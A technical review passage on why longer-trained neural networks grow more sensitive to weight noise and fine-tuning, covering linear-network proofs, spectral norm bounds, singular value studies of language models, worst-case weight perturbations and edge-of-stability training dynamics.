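This is the expression in Proposition 4.3 of Springer and colleagues. They state it as a lower bound, but their proof gives an equality for a network exactly on the plateau. The benefit of learning a singular value is proportional to its square, while the added damage is proportional to the value itself. Learning any value smaller than 2dγ² therefore raises the perturbed network's loss, and because the network learns values in decreasing order, so does learning every later one. Their Theorem 4.4 states that the perturbed loss keeps rising from that point. The formal version requires γ² above σd/d, twice the threshold given by the formula, because a real network only comes close to each plateau.

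### A worked case

If d = 4, γ² = 0.15 and the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, then the threshold 2dγ² is 1.2 and the constant term d³γ⁴ is 1.44.

| Values learned | Untouched loss | Rise from noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 1.44 | 22.69 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 6.24 | 11.49 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 8.64 | 9.89 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 9.84 | 10.09 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 10.44 | 10.44 |

With each singular value the network learns, its loss without noise falls, but noise increases the loss by more. The first two singular values are above 1.2, so learning them lowers the perturbed network's loss. Learning the last two, which are below 1.2, raises it. The perturbed loss therefore follows the same U-shape that Springer and colleagues measured when they added noise to a language model with 30 million weights.

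The noise in this example is large, with a norm about 57 per cent of each fully trained layer's norm. If γ² were 0.05, the threshold would be 0.4, below the smallest singular value. The perturbed loss would then fall throughout training, although sensitivity would still grow at every step.

If the norm of the noise is a fraction r of the fully trained layer's norm, the threshold 2dγ² equals 2r² times the average singular value. With 2 per cent noise, learning a singular value hurts the perturbed network only if that value is below 0.08 per cent of the average. In this model, catastrophic overtraining under light noise therefore occurs only if the target has a long tail of very small singular values.

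Sensitivity also grows when the noise is a fixed fraction of each layer's current norm rather than a fixed absolute size. In that case, γ² grows in proportion to Sₙ, and the total damage grows with Sₙ². Sₙ goes from 4 at the first plateau to 7.5 at the last, so the damage from proportional noise increases by a factor of about 3.5. With fixed noise, the training-dependent part of the damage less than doubles.

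### Average curvature rises while the steepest direction stays put

The formula for the expected loss also gives the Hessian trace. Small noise raises the loss by ½γ²·tr(H) on average, and the matching term in the formula is 2dγ²Sₙ, so the trace is 4dSₙ. In the worked case, the trace is 0 before any singular value has been learned, then rises to 64, 96, 112 and 120 as each one is learned.

The largest eigenvalue, by contrast, rises from 2σ₁ = 8 at the start to 4σ₁ = 16 once the network has learned the first value, and then stays there. Along the direction in weight space that strengthens or weakens a learned value σᵢ in both layers together, the curvature is 4σᵢ. Directions that mix two learned values σᵢ and σⱼ have a curvature of 2(σᵢ + σⱼ), and those that mix a learned value with an unlearned one have at most the same. None of these curvatures can exceed 4σ₁. This comparison across plateaus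 is a calculation from the model, not a published finding.

Published results agree with this at the end of training, when the network has learned all the singular values. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) considers a network of L layers reproducing a single singular value σ. Among all the minima, the balanced one has the smallest top eigenvalue, Lσ^(2−2/L). For two layers this is 2σ, which becomes 4σ here because our loss omits that paper's factor of ½. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) finds that in two-layer networks, choosing the solution with the lowest trace is nearly the same as choosing the one with the lowest sum of singular values, as expected if the lowest trace available for a given product is proportional to that sum.

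The plateaus before the last one are saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in some directions, so part of the increase in the trace comes from negative eigenvalues disappearing. The positive eigenvalues alone add up to 60, 85, 102, 113 and 120 over the five stages. The trace rises by 56 between the first plateau and the last, with 35 coming from greater upward curvature and 21 from the disappearance of downward curvature.

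Average damage from small noise therefore nearly doubles between the first plateau and the last, while the curvature of the worst direction does not change. The model can explain the growing harm from random noise, but not an increase in the largest eigenvalue late in training.

The largest eigenvalue also depends on less of the network than the trace does. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* finds that the flattest minimum for one singular value is exactly balanced, but the requirement is looser with several. According to *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025), a two-layer minimum with the lowest possible largest eigenvalue needs layers with the same largest singular value (spectral norm), but their smaller singular values need not match. An imbalance between those smaller values would still raise the trace, as an imbalance between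 the weights a and b does in the earlier toy network.

### Fine-tuning towards a different matrix

Springer and colleagues extend the model to fine-tuning by giving the network a second target, A_ft, with the same singular directions as the pretraining target but different singular values. During fine-tuning, each value the network has already learned moves from its pretraining size σᵢ to its new size φᵢ. A value that is still zero stays zero, because the gradient for each layer's weight has the other layer's weight as a factor, and that weight is also zero.

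They also allow a penalty, of strength μ, on the squared distance between the fine-tuned product W₁W₂ and the pretrained one. With the penalty, each learned value settles at (φᵢ + μσᵢ)/(1 + μ), a weighted average of its old and new sizes. The pretraining loss rises by

Σ (φᵢ − σᵢ)²/(1 + μ)², summed over the n learned values.

Pretraining for longer adds another positive term to this sum, so the loss of pretrained ability grows with the number of singular values learned. This is Theorem 4.6, the progressive sensitivity result. Its informal statement assumes that nearly all the new singular values are larger than the old ones, but the formal proof requires only that they differ.

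Greater sensitivity does not necessarily make the fine-tuned network worse at the pretraining task, because each new value also lowers the untouched loss by σₙ². Without a penalty, learning the n-th value is harmful on balance if (φₙ − σₙ)² exceeds σₙ², which for positive singular values means φₙ > 2σₙ. Springer and colleagues call two tasks (α, r)-misaligned when φᵢ > ασᵢ for every i above r. They prove in Theorem 4.7 that if α is large enough, the pretraining loss after fine-tuning keeps rising once the network has learned the first r values. The formal proof uses α = 4 to leave room for approximation errors.

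Catastrophic overtraining occurs in this model only when fine-tuning strongly amplifies components that were weak in pretraining. A task that weakens or even removes a pretrained component can at most undo the gain from learning that component in pretraining.

A penalty raises the threshold from 2σₙ to (2 + μ)σₙ, so harm begins later. Suppose the pretraining values are again 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and the fine-tuning values are 5, 3, 2.5 and 1.75. The ratios of new to old are then 1.25, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

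| Values learned before fine-tuning | Pretraining loss, no penalty | Pretraining loss, μ = 1 | Fine-tuning loss, no penalty | Fine-tuning loss, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 5.50 | 18.31 | 18.56 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 9.31 | 9.81 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 1.31 | 3.06 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 5.81 | 1.45 | 0.00 | 1.45 |

All four columns give losses after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning loss excludes the penalty. The penalty moves the best stopping point for pretraining from two learned singular values to three, but it worsens the fit to the new task in every row. Theorem 4.7 states both effects. The formal statement in the appendix reverses two of the inequalities, which would mean that a stronger penalty makes the harm start earlier, but the proof and the main text support the version given here.

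The comparison in the table also has a weakness. Without a penalty, the network that stopped after two values keeps a lower pretraining loss than the fully pretrained one, partly because it has barely begun to fit the new task. Its fine-tuning loss is 9.31, against 0 for the fully pretrained network. Springer and colleagues assume that fine-tuning is too short for the missing values to grow from their tiny initial weights. If it were long enough, all four networks would end up with the same singular values and the same pretraining loss of 5.81, however long their pretraining had been.

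For the same reason, longer pretraining always improves the fit to the new task when there is no penalty. But Springer and colleagues also found that some language models did worse on the fine-tuning task itself after longer pretraining, which the theorem does not explain.

The fine-tuning theorem also doesn't hold the size of the weight change fixed. Fine-tuning changes each additional singular value the network has learned, so the weights move farther from a later checkpoint. In the example without a penalty, the squared distance moved by the two layers grows from 0.11 for the first checkpoint to 1.75 for the last. The damage grows more slowly, from 1 to 5.81, so the damage per unit of squared distance falls from about 9.0 to 3.3. The later network forgets more because fine-tuning changes more of it.

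In the 30-million-weight language model, by contrast, the distance the weights moved during fine-tuning hardly depended on the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning damages later checkpoints more in both the theorem and the experiment, but seemingly for different reasons. The noise calculation better fits the usual meaning of progressive sensitivity, because it applies the same perturbation to every checkpoint.

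### How far the model reaches

Sensitivity in the linear network stops growing once the network has learned the last singular value. The loss without noise is then zero, so further training changes nothing. A language model never reaches that point, so a fairer comparison might be a target with a very long tail of ever smaller singular values. If the values are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, doubling the training time roughly doubles the number learned, because the time to learn a value σ is proportional to 1/σ. Each doubling then adds about 0.69 to the sum of the learned values, and therefore to the damage from noise, while halving the loss without noise, so the added damage must eventually exceed the improvement. If the singular values fall off faster, their sum converges and sensitivity levels off.

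It is less clear whether networks with nonlinear layers learn in the same way. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer on hierarchically structured data, and its learning curves resembled those of the linear network. They caution that this resemblance probably depends on the problem. Gidel and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out nonlinearity, large depth and the randomness of training on small batches.

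The growth in sensitivity also depends on the loss. Squared error has the same curvature with respect to the output whatever the network has learned. The cross-entropy loss used for language models curves less as the model's probability for the right token approaches 1, which counteracts this growth. Normalization layers can also counteract it as the weights grow.

Depth changes how curvature depends on the singular values. With three balanced layers, the top eigenvalue is 3σ^(4/3) instead of the two-layer value of 2σ, so curvature is higher for large singular values and lower for very small ones. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) finds a similar split in a simplified linear network, where extra layers increase the largest eigenvalue at a balanced minimum if a measure of the dataset's difficulty is above one and reduce it if the measure is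 below one.

The noise calculation assumes that the layers stay balanced, which follows from smooth training on the whole dataset. Training on small random batches can upset this balance. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, which trains on such batches, in deep linear networks. In these networks, it leads to one particular value of the Hessian trace, which can be above the minimum the problem allows. Two networks that have learned the same singular values could therefore differ in their sensitivity to noise.

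The linear model leaves out the learning-rate schedule, which is probably its most important omission for language models. In the linear model, the learning rate only sets how quickly the network moves from one plateau to the next. Halving it and doubling the number of steps gives the same weights and sensitivity. Even the finite-step result of Gidel and colleagues requires a learning rate below 1/(2σ₁), half the rate at which training would become unstable at the final minimum for uncorrelated inputs. Lowering the rate towards the end of a run could only slow the growth of sensitivity in this model. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) report that lowering the learning rate in language models instead increases the sharpness of the pretrained network and makes it forget more during fine-tuning.

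## Singular values and worst-case weight changes in deep networks

In the two-layer linear network, noise in one layer reaches the output multiplied by the other layer's weights. With more layers, these multiplications compound. Earlier layers set the size of the signal that the changed weights act on, and later layers can magnify the resulting error.

### How layers amplify a change

The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, used spectral norms to limit how far a network's output can move when all its layers change at once. For d layers with weights W₁, …, W_d, changes U₁, …, U_d and an input of length at most B, they proved that

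change in output ≤ eB · (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖),

where e is about 2.718. The network must consist of weight matrices separated by ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero, and it must have no biases or normalization layers. Each ‖Uᵢ‖ must also be at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d.

The proof bounds the error layer by layer. A ReLU cannot increase the distance between two signals, so a changed layer multiplies the error it receives by at most ‖W‖ + ‖U‖, which is at most (1 + 1/d)‖W‖ because ‖U‖ is at most ‖W‖/d. Over d layers, the factors of (1 + 1/d) multiply to less than e. Each layer's own change also adds a new error of at most ‖U‖ times the length of the original signal, and that length is at most B times the product of the earlier spectral norms.

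Suppose a network has three layers with spectral norm 2, and each changes by a matrix of norm 0.1. The product of the layer norms is 8 and the ratios of change to layer norm sum to 0.15, so the bound is 1.2 times eB. If training raises each spectral norm to 3, the product becomes 27 and the sum 0.1, so the same change gives a bound of 2.7 times eB, which is 2.25 times as large. The factor is 1.5² because the bound multiplies each layer's change by the norms of the other two layers. In a network with 30 layers, the factor would be 1.5²⁹, or about 128,000.

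If the changes grow in proportion to the weights, the bound rises by a factor of 3.375 instead of 2.25. The bound also depends on how the norms are distributed across the layers. Multiplying the first layer by 4 and dividing the other two by 2 leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but the spectral norms go from 2, 2, 2 to 8, 1, 1. This raises the bound from 1.2eB to 1.7eB for changes of norm 0.1, but doesn't affect it for changes proportional to the weights.

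The bound limits the change in a network's output, not the rise in its loss. A classifier's prediction changes only if the change in output exceeds the margin, the gap between the score of the right class and the highest score of any other. In the proof by Neyshabur and colleagues, the noise that a network can tolerate is proportional to the margin divided by the (d − 1)th power of the layers' common spectral norm. In the three-layer example, tolerance falls by a factor of 2.25 if the margin stays the same. If the margin grows by a factor of 3.375, as the product of the norms does, tolerance rises by half. Growth in the spectral norms therefore makes predictions more fragile only if the margin grows by a smaller factor than the (d − 1)th power of the norm.

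### Why the bound is loose

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the product of spectral norms as a chain of Lipschitz constants. Each constant is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify the distance between two signals. Real signals rarely undergo the largest magnification in every layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both spectral norms are 2, so their product is 4, but the two layers together leave inputs with positive coordinates unchanged.

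The gap is especially wide for random errors. The stable rank of a matrix measures how evenly its stretching is spread over its singular directions. It equals ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖², where ‖W‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix with 1,000 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 1,000. If one of those values grows to 5, the stable rank falls to 41 and the spectral norm, which is the layer's factor in the product, rises fivefold. But a random error has only a thousandth of its squared length along the stretched direction, so its typical length after multiplication rises by about 1 per cent.

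Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained much tighter bounds by computing them numerically for particular networks. When the bound on damage from a weight change rises, the damage can rise but does not necessarily do so.

Normalization layers further weaken the link between spectral norms and sensitivity. If each layer in the three-layer example divided its output by that output's length, growth of the spectral norms from 2 to 3 would not amplify anything. A weight change of norm 0.1 would fall from 5 per cent of each layer's norm to 3.3 per cent and would probably do less damage, whereas the formula for networks without normalization gives 2.25 times as much. Transformers also add each block's output to a running sum, so part of the signal bypasses the block and a simple product of spectral norms no longer describes the network.

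### How spectra change during training

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values of the weight matrices in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a transformer language model. In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank of nearly every weight matrix fell. Effective rank measures how evenly the total of the singular values is spread among them. It is usually the exponential of the entropy of each value's fraction of the total, though Yunis and colleagues use the entropy itself.

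Effective rank and stable rank can behave very differently. In the example with 1,000 singular values, increasing one value from 1 to 5 cuts the stable rank from 1,000 to 41 but the effective rank only from 1,000 to 996. A marked fall in effective rank therefore means many singular values have changed relative to one another, but it does not show how much the spectral norm has grown.

The faster growth of large singular values agrees with the linear model. The model also assumes that the directions one layer stretches most are the ones the next layer stretches most, but Yunis and colleagues found only weak alignment between neighbouring layers. This alignment appeared soon after training began and then became more diffuse. Weak alignment is one reason to expect less amplification than the product of spectral norms allows.

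Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks, and in the transformer it also made neighbouring layers align much more closely. Weight decay could therefore reduce amplification by shrinking the weights, but also increase it by aligning the directions that the layers stretch most.

Random matrix theory gives a way to tell which singular values training has changed. The singular values of a large matrix of independent random weights follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has sharp lower and upper edges. Values outside this range suggest learned structure. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) applied this test to BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-410M in *Small Singular Values Matter*. Pythia-410M is a language model with 410 million weights and public checkpoints from throughout its training.

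By the end of training (143,000 steps), the value matrix in one of Pythia's later blocks had developed strong outlier singular values above the upper edge of the random distribution. This matrix determines the information that attention passes on. The attention-output matrix stayed much closer to the random distribution. An earlier block had fewer and smaller outliers, so a measurement from a single layer can misrepresent the whole network.

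Staats and colleagues also compared each matrix's singular directions with the main directions of variation in its inputs. The two already overlapped after 1,000 steps for large singular values, but only later in training for the smallest singular values in the feedforward layers.

Small singular values can carry information because many of these matrices are not square. In a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest, so none start near zero. Training can make a direction less important by shrinking its singular value. In a square random matrix, many singular values start close to zero, so shrinking them further changes little.

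The pattern is less regular in a larger model. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, studied the billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open language model, after training on 20 billion, 100 billion, 400 billion and 4 trillion tokens. Both the spectral and Frobenius norms peaked at about 100 billion tokens. From 100 billion tokens onwards, some layers had much lower effective ranks than the rest.

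With only four training budgets, the true peak could lie anywhere between 20 and 400 billion tokens. The training data also differed between budgets. Borodin and colleagues had a sample of 100 billion tokens, so their 400-billion-token model saw repeated text, and the model trained on 4 trillion tokens came from the OLMo team. The runs by Borodin and colleagues each followed a full cosine schedule down to a tenth of the maximum learning rate, so differences in the final learning rate do not explain the peak among those runs.

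A fall in norms after 100 billion tokens could contribute to progressive sensitivity in OLMo 2 rather than reduce it. The model normalizes the queries and keys used by attention, as well as the output of each attention and feedforward block, so multiplying a query, value or feedforward output matrix by a constant leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Shrinking such a matrix makes noise of a fixed absolute size more harmful, because the noise is then larger relative to the weights.

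The shape of the spectrum also changed. After 20 billion tokens, the attention matrices had begun to develop a power-law tail, in which values become rarer only gradually as they get larger. From 100 billion tokens, their spectrum had several narrow peaks and separate outliers that neither a power law nor the Marchenko–Pastur distribution described well. The feedforward matrices kept a power-law tail, though the fit worsened with more training. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) derives a spectrum with a random-looking bulk and a power-law tail from the randomness of training on small batches. This predicted spectrum matches the early attention spectra better than the later ones.

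Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, report a seemingly contrary result. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with between 124 million and 2 billion weights and divided each matrix's singular values by their sum. The resulting distribution settled early in training, although the weights kept changing long afterwards. In the smallest model, the distribution's change per step fell from a peak of about 0.01 to about 0.0001 after roughly the first 1,000 steps.

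This is compatible with a growing spectral norm. Dividing by the sum removes the overall scale, so a matrix whose singular values all double appears unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also compared each spectrum with the final one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two spectra have the same shape. In the example with 1,000 singular values, where one value grows fivefold, the spectra before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.992. A measure dominated by the bulk of the spectrum can easily fail to detect growth in the outliers that determine the spectral norm.

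Their mathematical explanation covers only part of the usual training setup. It applies to a one-layer transformer trained on all its data at a constant learning rate, and it assumes that weight norms increase at every step, which they justify by the absence of weight decay. Borodin and colleagues trained with weight decay, and the weight norms in their networks did not keep growing.

Singular value spectra also vary with depth in trained models. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eleven public GPT-2-style checkpoints in several languages. Effective rank drops in the last few layers, while the Frobenius norms of the matrices that write to the residual stream rise almost linearly with depth. The comparison does not show when in training this pattern appears.

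### Damage from changing the singular values

Yunis et al., Staats et al. and Borodin et al. also changed the singular values and measured the effect on performance. At points throughout training, Yunis et al. zeroed either the larger or the smaller half of the singular values in nearly every matrix and measured the loss. Removing the smaller half left the loss close to that of the full network, so the larger singular values account for most of what the network has learned.

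The experiment tracks damage over training but does not keep the size of the weight change fixed. As the largest singular values grow, the smaller half of the singular values accounts for less of the matrix, so removing it is a smaller relative change. The network could therefore become more sensitive to a change of fixed relative size even if the gap between the two losses stayed constant.

Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity severely for every matrix type. In the feedforward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle, even though it changed the weights less in Frobenius norm. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does, even within a single matrix.

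In a second experiment, they removed singular values from BERT either before or after fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, while removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important through fine-tuning. The difference could also arise because fine-tuning can repair the damage when the removal comes first.

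A smaller experiment by Staats and colleagues suggests that learning more structure can make a network more robust. They trained two image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the partly frozen one 46 per cent. They then removed singular values making up 80 per cent of the total in the first two layers. The normal network still scored about 50 per cent, while the partly frozen one fell to chance. When a few singular values carry most of the information, a network can lose the rest with little loss of accuracy. This does not contradict the noise results, because noise also disturbs the important directions.

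Borodin and colleagues shuffled the singular values of a matrix among its singular directions. Shuffling all of them reduced the model's quality almost to zero, but shuffling only the bulk did little harm. They also trained OLMo 2 further on mathematics, then restored the singular values from before this training. Accuracy on mathematics problems did not change, because the further training had mainly rotated the singular directions. Two checkpoints with nearly identical singular values can therefore behave very differently, and could also differ in sensitivity.

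These experiments link particular parts of the spectrum to damage, but none measures both the spectrum and the damage from fixed noise on the same series of checkpoints. The evidence that growing singular values cause progressive sensitivity in deep networks is therefore still indirect. It consists of a proof for linear networks, a loose upper bound for ReLU networks and spectral trends that differ between architectures.

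### Finding the worst weight change

The bound allows for the most harmful weight change. To measure worst-case sensitivity directly, a researcher looks for the change Δ, of length at most ρ, that raises the loss most:

worst-case rise = max L(θ + Δ) − L(θ), over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ.

An exact search for the worst-case weight change is impractical in a large network, so researchers usually use a linear approximation of the loss. The gradient term gᵀΔ is largest at Δ = ρg/‖g‖, where it equals ρ‖g‖, as given earlier. The training method sharpness-aware minimization uses this step.

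Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, limited the change to each weight separately. If no weight may change by more than ε, then to first order the loss rises most when every weight changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The rise is about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If only n weights may change, the most harmful ones to change are the n with the largest absolute gradients.

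They tested this on finished networks for several tasks. ResNet-34, an image classifier, had 72.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Random weight changes limited to 0.001 had almost no effect on it, but gradient-based changes with the same limit reduced its accuracy to 22.2 per cent. A translation transformer scored 35.33 points on BLEU, a standard translation score. Gradient-based changes of 0.001 lowered its score by only 1.71 points, but changes of 0.01 reduced it nearly to zero. Random changes of 0.01 lowered it by 0.51 points.

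Random trials miss these changes because a random change has only a small component along any one direction. In a network with a million weights, a random change causes on average about 0.08 per cent of the first-order damage caused by a gradient-based change of the same length, and repeating the trial a thousand times would barely help.

The gradient-based method can miss the worst change near a minimum, where the gradient is small and may not point in the direction of highest curvature. Sun and colleagues prove that the damage it finds approaches the true maximum as the change shrinks, but their error estimate grows as the gradient gets smaller, and the proof assumes that the loss is convex. If training reduces the gradient, the approximation is reliable only for smaller weight changes, so it could understate the worst-case sensitivity of late checkpoints more than that of early ones. Recomputing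 the gradient over several small steps reduces this problem but takes more computation.

### When a few weights matter most

Sun and colleagues also tested changes limited to 100 weights. Changing 100 chosen weights in ResNet-34 by up to 1, a large change for most weights, cut accuracy to 0.1 per cent, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes. Changing 100 random weights by the same amount had no noticeable effect. In the translation transformer, changing 100 chosen weights reduced the score to zero, while changing random ones lowered it by only 0.08 points. However, their recurrent language model withstood changes of up to 10 in the 100 chosen weights.

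The perturbation bound helps explain why a concentrated change can have such a large effect. Changing one weight by 1 changes its matrix by a spectral norm of 1. Random noise in a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix would need a standard deviation of about 0.011 in each of the 4.2 million weights to reach the same norm. The total length of that noise would be about 23, compared with 1 for the single change. A concentrated change therefore has a much larger effect for its length, provided that it acts on a strong signal.

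A weight's influence depends on the size of its input. If a weight multiplies input x and changes by δ, the output changes by δx. If one input is a thousand times larger than the rest, the weights that multiply it are a thousand times more influential to first order, provided later layers are equally sensitive to all the weights' outputs. Transformers often have such outlier activations, and Yu and colleagues (2025) traced some of them to individual weights, which they called super weights.

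Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test of setting super weights to zero. Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, which correspond to rises in loss of about 8.2 and 8.4. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell to near random guessing in the smaller model. In the larger one it fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so a model can keep much of its multiple-choice accuracy even when it predicts text very badly.

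The influential positions were nearly the same for every input. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights in the down-projection matrices, the last matrices in the feedforward blocks, produced the largest activation spikes. Nine positions appeared for every passage, and only 58 appeared across all 1,000.

A weight's size does not reliably identify it as a super weight. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone, and setting them to zero had no measurable effect. They conclude that not all language models suffer this collapse. But the result doesn't rule out super weights in those models, because a search based on activations might have found different weights.

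Small changes to these positions can also do harm. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy. When they updated only the 4,096 highest-ranked positions, accuracy fell from 60.65 to 26.3 per cent. Updating the same number of random positions in the down-projection matrices raised accuracy to 64.18 per cent. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 420 steps, each weight could probably have moved by only about 0.04. This result does not show how ordinary fine-tuning affects a network, because ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over many more weights.

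Hardware faults raise a similar concern. One wrong bit in a stored weight can change the weight slightly or by many orders of magnitude, depending on the bit's position. A test that averages over random errors can therefore make a network look robust even though rare errors would ruin it.

### No comparison of early and late checkpoints

None of these studies compares early and late checkpoints under a worst-case weight change of fixed size. Sun and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues report damage for finished networks, so it is unknown whether changing a given number of chosen weights can do more harm after longer training. It is also unclear when super weights become influential. Setting the same positions to zero in a series of OLMo checkpoints would be a simple way to find out.

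Such a comparison would need several perturbation sizes, because the result could reverse. Suppose an early checkpoint has a gradient of length 0.5 and a sharpness of 50, and a late one has a gradient of length 0.1 and a sharpness of 200. If the gradient points along the direction of highest curvature, the worst-case rise in loss for a perturbation of size ρ is ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λmax. At ρ = 0.001, the rise is about 0.0005 for the early checkpoint and 0.0002 for the late one. At ρ = 0.1, it is 0.30 for the early checkpoint and 1.01 for the late one. The late checkpoint looks less sensitive at the smaller size because its gradient is smaller, but its higher curvature makes it look more sensitive at the larger size.

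## How the learning rate limits curvature during training

The late checkpoint in the last example had a sharpness of 200. Gradient descent can stay at that point only if its learning rate is 0.01 or lower. With a larger rate, each step overshoots the minimum along the steepest direction by more than the previous step did, and the weights move away. The learning rate therefore limits how sharp a network can become during training, and lowering the rate raises the limit.

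### The stability limit

Consider a single direction in which the loss is ½λx², where λ is the curvature and x is the distance from the bottom. The gradient is λx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum, x, by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, x shrinks steadily. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If ηλ is above 2, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. The largest stable curvature is therefore 2/η.

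With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the curvature limit is 200. In a direction with curvature 210, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, so the error grows a hundredfold in about 48 steps. After the learning rate decays to 0.001, the limit is 2,000, and each step multiplies the error in the same direction by 0.79, so the error shrinks.

With many weights, the error along each Hessian eigenvector is multiplied by its own factor at each step, and the largest eigenvalue determines whether training is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, both errors shrink. At 0.11, the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 20 grows by a fifth per step, while the other still shrinks.

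### Sharpness rises to the limit and stops

A quadratic loss has constant curvature, so a stable learning rate stays stable. In neural networks, the curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues tracked this change under full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on the whole training set. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They first trained it with a learning rate of 2/600, low enough that sharpness never reached the limit of 600. With a squared-error loss, sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, which they called progressive sharpening.

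At a learning rate η of 0.01, sharpness rose to 200, which equals 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the loss kept falling over longer periods, with occasional rises, and sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. The next few eigenvalues also rose to near 2/η.

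In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. Sharpness immediately began to rise and leveled off again near 300. This is strong evidence that the learning rate had been limiting sharpness, because the network and the data were the same before and after the cut.

The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, in larger image classifiers and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. In a VGG image classifier trained with almost infinitely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below the limit throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the network trained in 329 steps at a rate of 0.16. The limit at that rate is 12.5, so practical learning rates can keep sharpness far below the level it would otherwise reach.

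Below the limit, the learning rate often affects only the speed of training. In many of the networks, 100 steps at 0.01 led to nearly the same sharpness as 50 steps at 0.02. The linear model of Springer and colleagues behaves this way throughout training. At the edge of stability, two learning rates lead to different weights even when the product of learning rate and number of steps is the same.

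### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain how gradient descent survives at the edge. Let x be the distance the weights have swung along the steepest direction and y the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the edge, one step changes them approximately to

x → −(1 + ηy)x and y → y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α measures how strongly an ordinary gradient step raises sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. While x is tiny, sharpness rises by about ηα per step. Once sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and the swings in x grow exponentially. By the second equation, sharpness starts to fall when x² exceeds 2α/β. Once it drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. For example, if η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 20,000, sharpness rises by about 1 per step while the swings are small and falls once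 they exceed 0.1.

The term ½βx² comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Its effect can be seen in the average loss on the two sides of a swing, which exceeds the loss in the middle by ½x² times the sharpness. The same formula gives the damage from a weight perturbation of length x along the steepest direction. Following the gradient reduces the excess by moving the weights to where sharpness is lower. Training at the edge therefore repeatedly perturbs the weights along the steepest direction and makes the network less sensitive to such perturbations.

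Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately minimizes the loss subject to sharpness staying at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes that only one eigenvalue becomes unstable, but in practice several are often near the limit. It also assumes that ordinary gradient steps raise sharpness, so it explains only why the rise stops.

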